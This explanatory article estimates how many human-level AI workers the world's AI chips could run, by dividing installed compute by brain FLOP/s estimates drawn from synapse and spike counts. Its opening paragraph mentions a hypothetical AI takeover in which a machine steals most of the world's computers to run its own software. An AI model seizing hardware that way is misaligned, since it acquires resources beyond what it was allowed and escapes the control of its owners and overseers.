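# Counting human-equivalent AI workers by dividing global AI compute by the brain's FLOP/s

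## What the calculation does and what its terms mean

Dividing the world's AI computing capacity by an estimate of the computation one human brain performs gives a rough count of the human-level AI workers that existing hardware could run at once, if software as capable as a person existed. Grace (2016) asked an early version of this question in *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* She considered a familiar AI takeover scenario, in which a machine steals most of the world's computers to run its own software, and wanted to know how many minds those computers could run.

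Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had earlier compared computers with brains to forecast when the available hardware would match a human brain. The count instead converts a stock of hardware into a number of brains, which economists can use to represent labour supply. Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, starts from 100 million human-equivalent AIs, about one for each H100-class chip likely to exist in 2030, and assumes that their number doubles every year. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and economic growth, likewise includes "digital worker" equivalents whose number depends on the available compute. For scale, *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, puts the full-time workforce of the United States at 135 million.

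### The formula

The whole method fits on one line:

N = (C × u × s) / B

C is installed compute, the summed peak throughput of the AI chips in operation, in arithmetic operations per second. The utilisation, u, is the fraction of that peak that real workloads reach, which is always less than 1. The share of the chips allocated to the task is s. B is the brain estimate, a number of operations per second sufficient to do what a human brain does. The top of the fraction is the computation the task receives each second, and N is the number of brains that computation could match. *Counting AGIs* writes the same calculation as "Compute ÷ Inference per AGI = AGI Population", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system that can do virtually anything a human professional can. The post tries several divisors, including a brain estimate.

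Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, has a peak of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. If u and s are 1 and B is 10^15, one H100 equals two brains. But estimates of B commonly run from 10^13 to 10^17, a range that comes mainly from counting the signals that pass between brain cells. Across that range, one H100 equals anywhere from 200 brains down to 0.02 of a brain, or fifty chips per brain.

### Chips and operations

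A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, as digits and an exponent. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The computation in modern AI is mostly multiplications and additions that can run in parallel, and an accelerator is a chip that does many of them at once. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known kinds.

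One accelerator has several peak speeds, because it gets through short numbers faster than long ones. The H100 data sheet from NVIDIA (2024) lists 4,000 trillion operations per second on numbers eight bits long, with a footnote that halves the figure for work "without sparsity" (sparsity is a shortcut by which the chip skips over zeros). At sixteen bits the speed halves again. At sixty-four bits, a length common in scientific simulation, 60 trillion remain. The choice of row in this table moves the answer by a factor of more than sixty before anyone has looked at a brain:

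| H100 number format | Peak, trillion operations per second | Brains if B = 10^13 | Brains if B = 10^15 | Brains if B = 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 4,000 | 400 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 64-bit | 60 | 6 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |

The usual brain estimates do not specify a number format, so by convention the calculation uses the row for 8-bit without sparsity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives the H100's exact peak as 1,979 trillion operations per second and uses it as a unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Amazon's Trainium2 chip, with a peak of 1,299 trillion, is 0.66 H100e, and an Nvidia GB200 is 2.53. A unit of peak speed suits training models better than running them day to day, but AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*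 treats it as a strong proxy for both.

Measuring compute in H100e makes s easy to calculate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI could use about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world stock of over 15 million, so s is about 0.12 when counting only the AI workers OpenAI could run.

People disagree about what value s would take if human-level software appeared. *Counting AGIs* supposes that the developer would have little beyond the chips it trained on, because competitors would have taken the rest or because a government would keep the project on machines it could secure. A commenter under the post objected that a firm able to turn rented chips into skilled labour could outbid every other customer of the cloud companies, and would keep doing so until its software ran on most of the world's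 compute. Others replied that long-term contracts would slow this down. If the commenter is right, s ends up near 1, and the relevant number is N for the whole world.

### Models, tokens and utilisation

An AI model is a large set of learned numbers, called parameters, with rules for combining them. In training, a computer searches for those numbers by repeatedly running the model on examples and adjusting it. Inference is running the model afterwards. Training takes far more computation than a single use of the model. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a study of B for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

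N covers only inference, but training still matters because the machines used to train a model can run it once training ends. *Counting AGIs* gives a figure of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. If training took 100 days, the cluster delivered 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, that cluster would match about 2,400 brains.

Language models process text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. To read or write one token, a model uses each of its parameters once, and each use takes about two FLOP, a multiplication and an addition. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so it needs about 350 billion FLOP per token. Many later models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count toward the FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* guesses that GPT-5, released in 2025, has between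 50 and 300 billion active parameters, which comes to 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token.

Utilisation, u, is low in inference because chips can compute much faster than they can fetch data from memory. According to NVIDIA's data sheet, an H100 can fetch 3 trillion bytes a second and do about 2,000 trillion operations a second, so it must do more than 600 operations per byte to reach its peak. A model writing text for a single user does only two operations with each one-byte parameter it fetches, which leaves the arithmetic units mostly idle. Operators raise utilisation by serving many users with each pass through the parameters, but Epoch AI still assumes only 5% to 30%. With B at 10^15, an H100 would equal two brains at its peak and between 0.1 and 0.6 at that utilisation. Cunningham's rule of thumb of one human-equivalent per H100e is higher. It would fit a brain of 10^15 FLOP/s with chips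 running at half their peak, or a brain of 2 × 10^14 with chips running at a tenth of it.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that sends and receives electrical and chemical signals, and a human brain has somewhat under 100 billion of them. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long branching fibre called the axon. The branches end at synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where a spike can release chemicals that push the receiving neuron towards firing or hold it back. The synaptic weight is the expected size of this effect. It changes with experience, and such changes are a large part of what neuroscientists mean by learning.

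Most brain estimates count spikes through synapses. Each such event is one pulse arriving at one junction between neurons. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter account of the study in Carlsmith (2020), gives 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per neuron per second. Multiplying these gives 10^13 to 10^15 events a second, and allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each event gives the range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

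B is a rate of arithmetic at which a computer could perform the brain's tasks by some method, whether or not neurons themselves do floating-point arithmetic. It covers only arithmetic. Carlsmith assumes enough memory and internal communication to keep the arithmetic going, and he warns that his figures therefore cannot show which actual computers would be adequate. Memory can easily be the tighter limit. He cites Eugene Izhikevich, whose brain simulation had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step because he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights. At 80 gigabytes per H100, those weights would fill the memory of 125,000 chips.

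### Running brains and working hours

Because B is a rate, N is the number of brains running in real time, each doing as much in an hour as a person's brain does. This is also why Carlsmith's sample tasks have time limits, such as an hour to solve a complex software problem or a week to review a paper submitted to *Nature*. If the software allowed it, the same chips could run a tenth as many minds at ten times the speed, and N would not change. *Counting AGIs* gives two reasons for preferring to count in human equivalents. One AI running at ten times human speed does the work of ten people, and a future system might be a single program spread over many machines, with no separate individuals to count.

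The number of brains running in real time still has to be converted into a number of workers, because someone in a full-time job works about 40 of the week's 168 hours, while chips can run day and night. *Exponential Shift* (2025), a paper on how people adapt to AI in the economy, makes the same contrast between human and digital labour.

A bar chart in *Exponential Shift* shows digital systems operating almost without a break, while biology and labour law limit people to far fewer hours. Hardware that runs one brain continuously, for 168 hours a week, supplies 168 / 40 = 4.2 times the labour-hours of an employee who works 40. *Counting AGIs* uses a factor of 3 because it assumes a person works eight hours in every twenty-four, which ignores weekends off. With a 40-hour week, an H100 running the equivalent of two brains at its peak would supply 336 labour-hours a week, as much as 8.4 full-time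 employees.

Publications do not always distinguish between the two quantities. In its article on OpenAI, Epoch AI divides 10^25 FLOP per day by a brain of 10^15 FLOP/s and calls the result around 100,000 workers, but these are brains running around the clock. The article's preferred, token-based estimate assumes that a human works eight hours a day. Under that assumption, the 100,000 would become about 300,000. Below, a human-equivalent worker means one brain running in real time, unless a figure is labelled "labour-hours".

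### Two conditions

The formula gives a number of workers only if human-level software exists and needs about as much computation as a brain.

Hardware does not help meet the first condition. Carlsmith qualifies his central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s with the phrase "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". Tom Davidson's report on AI takeoff for Open Philanthropy also distinguishes the existence of AGI from the capacity to run enough copies of it, and N is relevant only to the capacity. Epoch AI avoids this problem by counting only tasks that models can already do, but its digital workers therefore cannot replace whole employees.

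Grace gives a limited defence of the second condition. She argues that brains are hardware that produces intelligent behaviour, so their efficiency falls within the possible range, and one data point is better than none. She adds that some routes to AI, especially brain emulation, might be expected to need about as much computation as the brain. Critics doubt that this applies to trained language models, which are very unlike brains.

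Carlsmith compares his task to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. That many bricks is enough, though a cleverer builder might need fewer. If B is a sufficient budget in this sense, the best possible software could run at least N workers on the chips. The first human-level software may be far less efficient. If it needed 10^16 FLOP/s per worker and B were 10^15, the formula would overstate the number of workers tenfold.

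## How much accelerator throughput is installed

No government or company keeps a public register of the world's AI chips, so C has to be estimated. The most detailed public estimate is Epoch AI's database of chip sales, which opened in January 2026 with a total of more than 15 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* gives a total of 17.1 million. It reports the same growth rate and Nvidia market share as Epoch AI, so its total is probably a later reading of the same database rather than an independent check.

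### From revenue to chips

Chip makers rarely disclose how many chips they sell, but listed companies have to report their revenue. Epoch AI uses this revenue to estimate Nvidia's chip sales. It takes the revenue from AI computing hardware in each quarterly report, divides it among chip models using the company's remarks to investors, and divides each model's revenue by its average price. An H100 cost about $25,000 in 2025, so $1 billion of H100 revenue means about 40,000 chips. Prices are the weakest part of the estimate, since reports of them vary and some of the revenue comes from complete servers.

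Epoch AI's model can be checked against shipment figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 6 million of their successor, Blackwell, outside China through October 2025. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately, so his figure corresponds to 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. A Blackwell chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100e, so using Huang's figures would add about 1.2 million H100e for Blackwell and subtract 0.3 million for Hopper. The net increase is about 5% of the world total at that time.

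Google designs its own TPUs but buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of that to TPUs for Google. Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the cost of the parts. The TPU v7, for example, costs about $5,000 to make and about $12,000 to buy.

Amazon disclosed in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in place. A month earlier, Epoch AI had estimated 2.5 million, 1.8 times the disclosed number, mostly from evidence about Amazon's data centres. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on outside estimates, which for 2025 range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). It estimates AMD's chips from revenue, much as it does Nvidia's, and has since added Cambricon, a smaller Chinese maker.

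These errors matter in proportion to each maker's size. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a graphic of shipments in the last quarter of 2025, has the following figures:

| Maker | Shipments, Q4 2025 (H100e) | Share of the five | Main evidence for the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 66% | Revenue divided by price |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% | Broadcom's revenue divided by price |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% | Revenue divided by price |
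| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% | Company disclosure |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% | Outside analysts |

A fourfold error about Huawei would change the quarter's total by less than a tenth, but a 20% error in Nvidia's prices would change it by more than that. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend from the central figure by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

The database covers only specialised data-centre chips. Epoch AI leaves out gaming graphics cards, chips for self-driving cars and Nvidia's lower-grade L40. As of February 2026, it also left out Amazon's new Trainium3 for lack of evidence. The chips Meta and Microsoft design for themselves are missing too, though there are far fewer of them than of Google's and Amazon's. Epoch AI's method treats L40 revenue as H100 revenue, so L40 sales are included in the H100 count, but the other gaps make the total too low. Gaming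 cards are the largest group by number, but data-centre products have brought in more than 80% of Nvidia's revenue since 2024, and graphics cards in people's homes are poorly suited to running large models.

Epoch AI never removes scrapped chips from its total, so it overstates the installed stock. The error is small while sales grow so quickly. The chips in Epoch AI's quarterly table for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100e. If all of them had been scrapped by the end of 2025, the world total would have been 8% lower.

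### From chips to operations per second

Totals in H100e weight each chip by its peak 8-bit speed. An A100, Nvidia's main AI chip before the H100, counts as 0.32, and a TPU v7 as about 2.3. The H20, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules for China, counts as 0.15. This weighting gives the newest chips a large share of the total. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, the most common versions of Blackwell, existed at the end of 2025 and made up about 40% of the world's throughput.

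Fewer chips are running than have been sold, because buyers need time to install them. About 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If chips start running one quarter after sale, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025; if they take two quarters, about 12 million were. The cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took around three months in May 2025 and weeks by the end of that year, which supports the higher figure. But Nvidia may record a sale when a server manufacturer receives the chips, before they reach a data centre, which would lengthen the delay between sale and use.

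Taking 16 million as the number running, the conversion is:

16,000,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 ≈ 3.2 × 10^22 operations per second

At 12 million it would be 2.4 × 10^22.

Both results are for 8-bit arithmetic, and they halve at 16 bits because a chip can do fewer multiplications at once on longer numbers. According to Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?*, a standard 32-bit number uses 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the digits. Shorter formats leave fewer bits for the digits, so the numbers are less exact, but the circuit that multiplies them is smaller and the same wires carry more of them.

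An 8-bit operation is less precise than a 16-bit one, although both count as one operation. Epoch AI chose the 8-bit figure because developers now widely use that format to run models, and the leading laboratories also use it in training. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI counts the 16-bit speed instead. A model that needs 16-bit numbers to work well would have only 1.6 × 10^22 operations per second available from the same 16 million H100 equivalents.

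### Growth and a figure for mid-2026

The best-known estimate is that installed AI compute has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. This is Epoch AI's finding, summarized in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). But the average includes 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and the compute sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reported in November that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

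The stock itself grew 2.6 times between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on another Epoch AI finding. About 12 million H100e had been sold by the middle of 2025, so the total by the middle of 2026 was about 31 million. Quarterly sales give a similar total. If sales grew at 2.5 times a year from the 4.5 million H100e in Voronoi's graphic, the next two quarters would add 5.7 million and then 7.1 million, for a total of about 33 million.

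Thirty-one million H100e have a peak of 6.1 × 10^22 operations per second. Assuming the same installation lags as before, 20 to 25 million of them were running in mid-2026, with a combined peak of 4.0 to 5.0 × 10^22. That is about 1.5 times the end-2025 figure of 3.2 × 10^22. Sales have continued to rise. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e and twice as many as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

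If the installed stock grows by a factor of 2.5 a year from 31 million H100e in mid-2026, it would reach about 190 million in mid-2028. At a factor of 3.3, it would reach about 340 million. Even the slower rate would take the stock past 100 million in the autumn of 2027, well before the 2030 date Cunningham gave for that many H100-class chips. It is doubtful that either rate can last. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that it will keep growing quickly after 2026.

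### How much of the peak a running model reaches

Epoch AI assumes that utilisation in inference is between 5% and 30%, a range that is wide partly because operators can choose how fast to serve each user. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models the trade-off between how fast a model writes for one user and the cost of each token. An operator who wants the fastest possible replies serves fewer users at once, and so gets less arithmetic out of each chip. The same hardware would therefore support fewer AI workers if they had to think quickly.

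ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assumes a much higher 40% to 70% for chips assigned to inference, but this seems to be the share of time the chips are busy, whereas Epoch AI's range is a share of peak arithmetic. A chip that is busy 55% of the time and reaches 30% of its peak while busy averages about 17% of its peak. Idle time matters less for the worker count than the shortfall while busy, because an owner with human-level software could fill the idle time with work.

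ChinaTalk's article also shows how much an estimate can depend on this number. It adds up the AI workloads in China, which need at least 558,000 H100e, and assumes that only 20% of the country's chips are at work at any moment. The result is 2.8 million H100e, almost the same as the 2.7 million that a colleague, Aqib Zakaria, had found by counting chips. But the 20% comes from conversations, with a range of 10% to 30%. The result would have been 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%, so the match between the two estimates is weak evidence for either.

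Measurements of real chips are scarce. In November 2026 Epoch AI published estimates from a new index, which rates chips by how many requests they could serve at once while a model works through a long task. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that a GB300 rates eight times as high as an H200 on this index. This lead is far larger than the GB300's lead in peak arithmetic because the index also reflects memory and the links between chips. When Epoch AI tested the index on the model Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput.

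By this index, the world's inference capacity grew by a factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026, while peak 8-bit throughput grew by a factor of 2.6. If the index's trend is accurate, each unit of peak throughput could do about 1.8 times as much inference work at the end of that year as at the start. A utilisation figure from the H100 years may then be too low for newer chips, at least for long tasks of this kind. However, the index models what hardware could do, and the Kimi K3 result is a reason to give less weight to its absolute levels.

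### Chips with other jobs

At any moment, many chips are training models or running experiments. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, and gave research the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At the 2025 split, counting only the chips already used for inference would roughly halve the estimate of a developer's AI workers. This reduction applies only while the developer keeps training new models at the same pace, because the research chips can also run the finished model. But if the developer wanted its AI workers to do AI research, they would need many of those chips for their experiments.

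Other chips do work unrelated to the leading language models. By outside estimates, recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, used about half of Meta's chips in mid-2025. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Some of that half still serves frontier AI, because it includes customers using Google's own Gemini models. The other half serves both Google DeepMind and internal uses such as recommendations. Epoch AI's first guess is that Google's and Meta's AI laboratories each get about half of their parent company's compute.

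These chips could run AI workers if their owners wanted them to, so an upper limit on the world's capacity should include them. But an estimate of how many workers would actually run has to allow for what the owners would give up, which in Meta's case is the system behind its advertising revenue.

### What one developer controls

Epoch AI has estimated the compute that five American developers were using in December 2025, whether they owned it or rented it:

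| Developer | H100e, central estimate | 90% interval | Share of 16 million running |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

Together they had about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the chips running. If the installation lag was two quarters, their share was 51% and OpenAI's was about 15%. The OpenAI figure has the best support. The company disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch AI converted this to chips using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. Dividing OpenAI's reported $16 billion of cloud computing spending by likely rental prices gives a broadly similar number. Neither method includes the chips Microsoft uses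 to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which may add about a quarter to OpenAI's figure.

OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e can perform 3.5 × 10^21 operations per second at peak 8-bit throughput. A developer's share of the world's compute can change quickly. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if two leading developers together started with 20% of the world's compute and kept a similar lead in growth rate, they would have about 80% within five years.

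The developers rent much of this hardware from a small group of owners. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a developer that wanted most of the world's chips would mainly have to bargain with those five. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A project that the American government confined to the United States could therefore use at most about 70% of the total.

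### The combined range

Together, the discounts give a range of about two orders of magnitude for the numerator. The calculation below starts from 6.1 × 10^22 operations per second, the combined throughput of all chips sold by mid-2026. If every running chip in the world ran AI workers, the highest result would be 16 times the lowest, mostly because of the range in utilisation. Letting the share of chips vary from one leading developer's to the whole world's adds another factor of ten, for a total of 160. The extremes are unlikely, since they require every discount to be at its worst or best at the same time. Uncertainty about the number of chips sold is much smaller, at most about 1.5 times in either direction.

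| Factor | Low | High | Assumptions at the low and high ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, as a share of chips sold | 0.6 | 0.8 | Lag of two quarters; lag of one |
| Number format | 0.5 | 1 | 16-bit; 8-bit |
| Utilisation in inference | 0.05 | 0.3 | Epoch AI's assumed range |
| **Product, all running chips** | 0.015 | 0.24 | 9 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^22 operations per second |
| Share of running chips used for AI workers | 0.1 | 1 | One leading developer; the whole world |
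| **Product, including that share** | 0.0015 | 0.24 | 9 × 10^19 to 1.5 × 10^22 operations per second |

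## Brain estimates from counting synapses and spikes

The brain estimate, B, is more uncertain than the chip supply it divides. Its usual range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s covers four orders of magnitude, and AI Impacts (2015), a research group that collected published estimates, found figures from 10^12 to 10^28. The most common method, called the mechanistic method, is to count the brain's signalling events and assign a number of arithmetic operations to each.

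A brain contains far more physical activity than anyone could simulate, so the method needs a rule for what to leave out. Carlsmith reasons that a process inside a cell affects the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that turns the same incoming signals into the same outgoing ones can therefore stand in for the cell, whatever chemistry it omits. The cost of modelling the whole brain is then a sum:

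FLOP/s for the brain = FLOP/s for standard neuron signalling + FLOP/s for learning + FLOP/s for other signals

Standard signalling covers the effect of a spike arriving at a synapse and whether the receiving neuron then fires a spike of its own.

### The number of synapses

Anatomists can count neurons fairly well. A 2009 count by Azevedo and colleagues found 86 billion in the adult male human brain, give or take 8 billion. Synapses are harder to count. They are 200 to 500 nanometres across, so only an electron microscope shows them, and they start to decay shortly after death.

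Most estimates give an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 10^14 to 10^15 in the whole brain. The figures Carlsmith cites include 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 from AI Impacts and 10^15 from the neuroscientist Henry Markram.

### How often spikes arrive

Some neurons can fire more than 300 times a second, but recordings from living animals mostly show between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second. These rates may overstate the average, because the usual recording methods tend to pick out the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so seldom that recordings can miss them.

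Energy use provides a separate check on estimates of spike rates. A neuron uses energy to pump ions back across its membrane after each spike, and the brain's energy supply is limited. From this, Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, average 0.16 spikes per second. When he chose all his assumptions to favor a low energy use per spike, the average rose to 0.94. A rate of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and a rate of 13 would take more than the whole body does.

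Carlsmith gives this calculation the most weight and uses a range of 0.1 to 1 spike per second. The experts he consulted tended to use 1 to 10. An average of 10 would raise the top of his range tenfold, but it would also mean that Lennie's figure is too low by a factor of about 60.

Researchers cannot yet settle the question by direct measurement. They can record spikes from only a limited number of neurons at once, and brain scanners such as fMRI are much coarser. Researchers also cannot record from all of a single neuron's synapses at once, so the full pattern of input to a neuron in a living brain is unknown.

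Together, the synapse counts and firing rates give 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second. Multiplying the AI Impacts synapse count by Lennie's average rate of 0.16 spikes per second gives 3 to 5 × 10^13, and even his deliberate overestimate of 0.94 gives only 1.7 to 3 × 10^14. A total near 10^15 requires both a high synapse count and a high firing rate, and Carlsmith suggests that the brain might not have enough energy for both. A range of 10^13 to 10^14 therefore seems easier to defend, though Lennie's figures are for the cortex, and some cells elsewhere, such as the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, are more active.

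### Operations per spike

The simplest model uses one FLOP for each spike that arrives, to add the synaptic weight to a running total of the receiving neuron's voltage. It needs no multiplication because a spike is either present or absent. Artificial neural networks also have to multiply each weight by its input, because their units send graded values.

These additions do not have to be very precise. Koch estimated in 1999 that a neuron's voltage carries 6 to 7 bits, and Bartol and colleagues found in 2015 that a synapse's strength carries at least 4.7 bits. Other researchers have argued that some synapses have only two distinguishable strengths. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate, which fits the convention of measuring chips by their peak 8-bit performance.

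Real synapses are more complicated than this, partly because they are unreliable. The chance that a spike releases any chemical varies from less than 10% at some synapses to more than 90% at others. Imitating this with random numbers should take little compute, and most network models leave it out. But Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist who builds detailed models of neurons, told Carlsmith that the brain might use the randomness in more complex ways.

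A spike's effect also lasts for some time, as channels in the receiving membrane open and close. In 2010, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated that modelling this response would take at least 40 FLOP. Two other experts thought that a model could ignore the response or summarise it with little computation.

Carlsmith uses 100 FLOP per spike as his upper figure, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves a margin for whatever else the simple model misses. The size of that margin is a judgement. The range in FLOP per spike accounts for two of the four orders of magnitude between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, and the range in the number of spikes accounts for the other two.

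The calculation assumes that a synapse requires no computation when no spike is arriving. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, often once a millisecond. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that makes 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, so even at one FLOP per update, the estimate starts at the top of Carlsmith's range. He considers the idle updates an engineering problem that better hardware could avoid. Today's accelerators don't avoid them well because they work best on dense blocks of numbers, and would mostly multiply zeros in a model where few synapses are active at any moment.

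### Whether the neuron fires

There are at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, so one might expect the neurons themselves to add little to the total. But a neuron fires about once a second or less, and a simulation may have to check it every millisecond to find out when. A thousand checks for each spike roughly cancel out the difference in numbers. The cost then depends on the model of the neuron:

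| Model of the neuron | FLOP per time step | Time step | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified linear unit | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model | 13 | 1 ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, single compartment | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10^17 |

A rectified linear unit, common in artificial neural networks, outputs the sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Izhikevich's model has two equations and reproduces many firing patterns seen in real neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model calculates the flow of different ions through the membrane but ignores the neuron's shape. Carlsmith's range for firing is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and he considers 10^15 a reasonable default. He thinks modelling every neuron with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations would be overkill.

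Simple models have had some success at predicting real spikes. In one kind of experiment, researchers inject a fluctuating current into the body of a neuron in a dish and try to predict when it fires. A 2012 review by Naud and Gerstner found that simplified models got 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes right in pyramidal cells, the main type of neuron in the cortex.

A circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters also suggests that fine detail may not matter much. The circuit produces the rhythms that drive the stomach muscles. In 2004, Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties could produce nearly the same rhythm. But Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, pointed out to Carlsmith that the biological details help it switch smoothly between modes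 of operation, which most models cannot do.

All this is weak evidence about neurons at work in a human brain. Current injected into the cell body bypasses the dendrites, the branches where most synapses are. For most circuits, nobody knows what task the neurons perform, so it is unclear which of a model's errors matter. Carlsmith compares this to predicting who speaks when in a conversation, and how loudly, without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

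A better test would be a complete working model of a simple animal. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the real worm in a wide range of situations. A lack of computing power does not seem to be the main obstacle.

### Learning

Experience changes the brain, so a model that can do everything a brain does has to calculate those changes. The slowest changes are rare enough to add little computation. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses form, disappear and regrow over two weeks.

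Adjusting synaptic weights costs more, and neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain does it. The candidates differ in price:

- **Hebbian rules** strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it connects. They take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update.
- **Gradient descent**, the usual way of training artificial networks, roughly doubles the cost of running the network. Three of the experts Carlsmith consulted favoured estimates of about this size.
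- **The Benna–Fusi model** (2016) gives each synapse several linked variables that change at different speeds, which helps to keep new memories from overwriting old ones. It may cost 2 to 30 times as much as a model with one number per synapse.

By Lennie's estimates, more than half of the energy used in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, goes to standard signalling. If compute were proportional to energy use, including learning would less than double the compute needed. But a process that uses little energy can still take a lot of compute to simulate.

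Carlsmith budgets at most 100 FLOP per spike for learning, the same as for transmission, and calls this budget one of the largest uncertainties in the method. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain may also learn by tuning its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane. Ion channels greatly outnumber synapses, so a budget based on them would be much higher.

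### Other signals

Brain cells also communicate in ways that a spike count leaves out. Some of these signals are important for thinking, but they raise the estimate only if they need a lot of computation beyond what the budget already covers, which Carlsmith doubts.

Neuromodulators are chemicals that change the behaviour of whole groups of neurons. Many drift slowly through the fluid between cells, and their effects can last from a fraction of a second to many minutes. Because they act on groups, a model does not need to calculate their effects separately for each synapse. Some are also released rarely. For example, a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of a neuropeptide.

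Glia, the brain's other main class of cells, can do more than support neurons, which was the older view of their role. In zebrafish, glial cells called astrocytes track evidence that the animal's current actions are failing, and then trigger a change in behaviour. The human brain has about one glial cell per neuron, so if each took as much compute to model as a neuron, including glia would roughly double the total at most. A glial cell also uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, according to a 2012 estimate by Zhu and colleagues.

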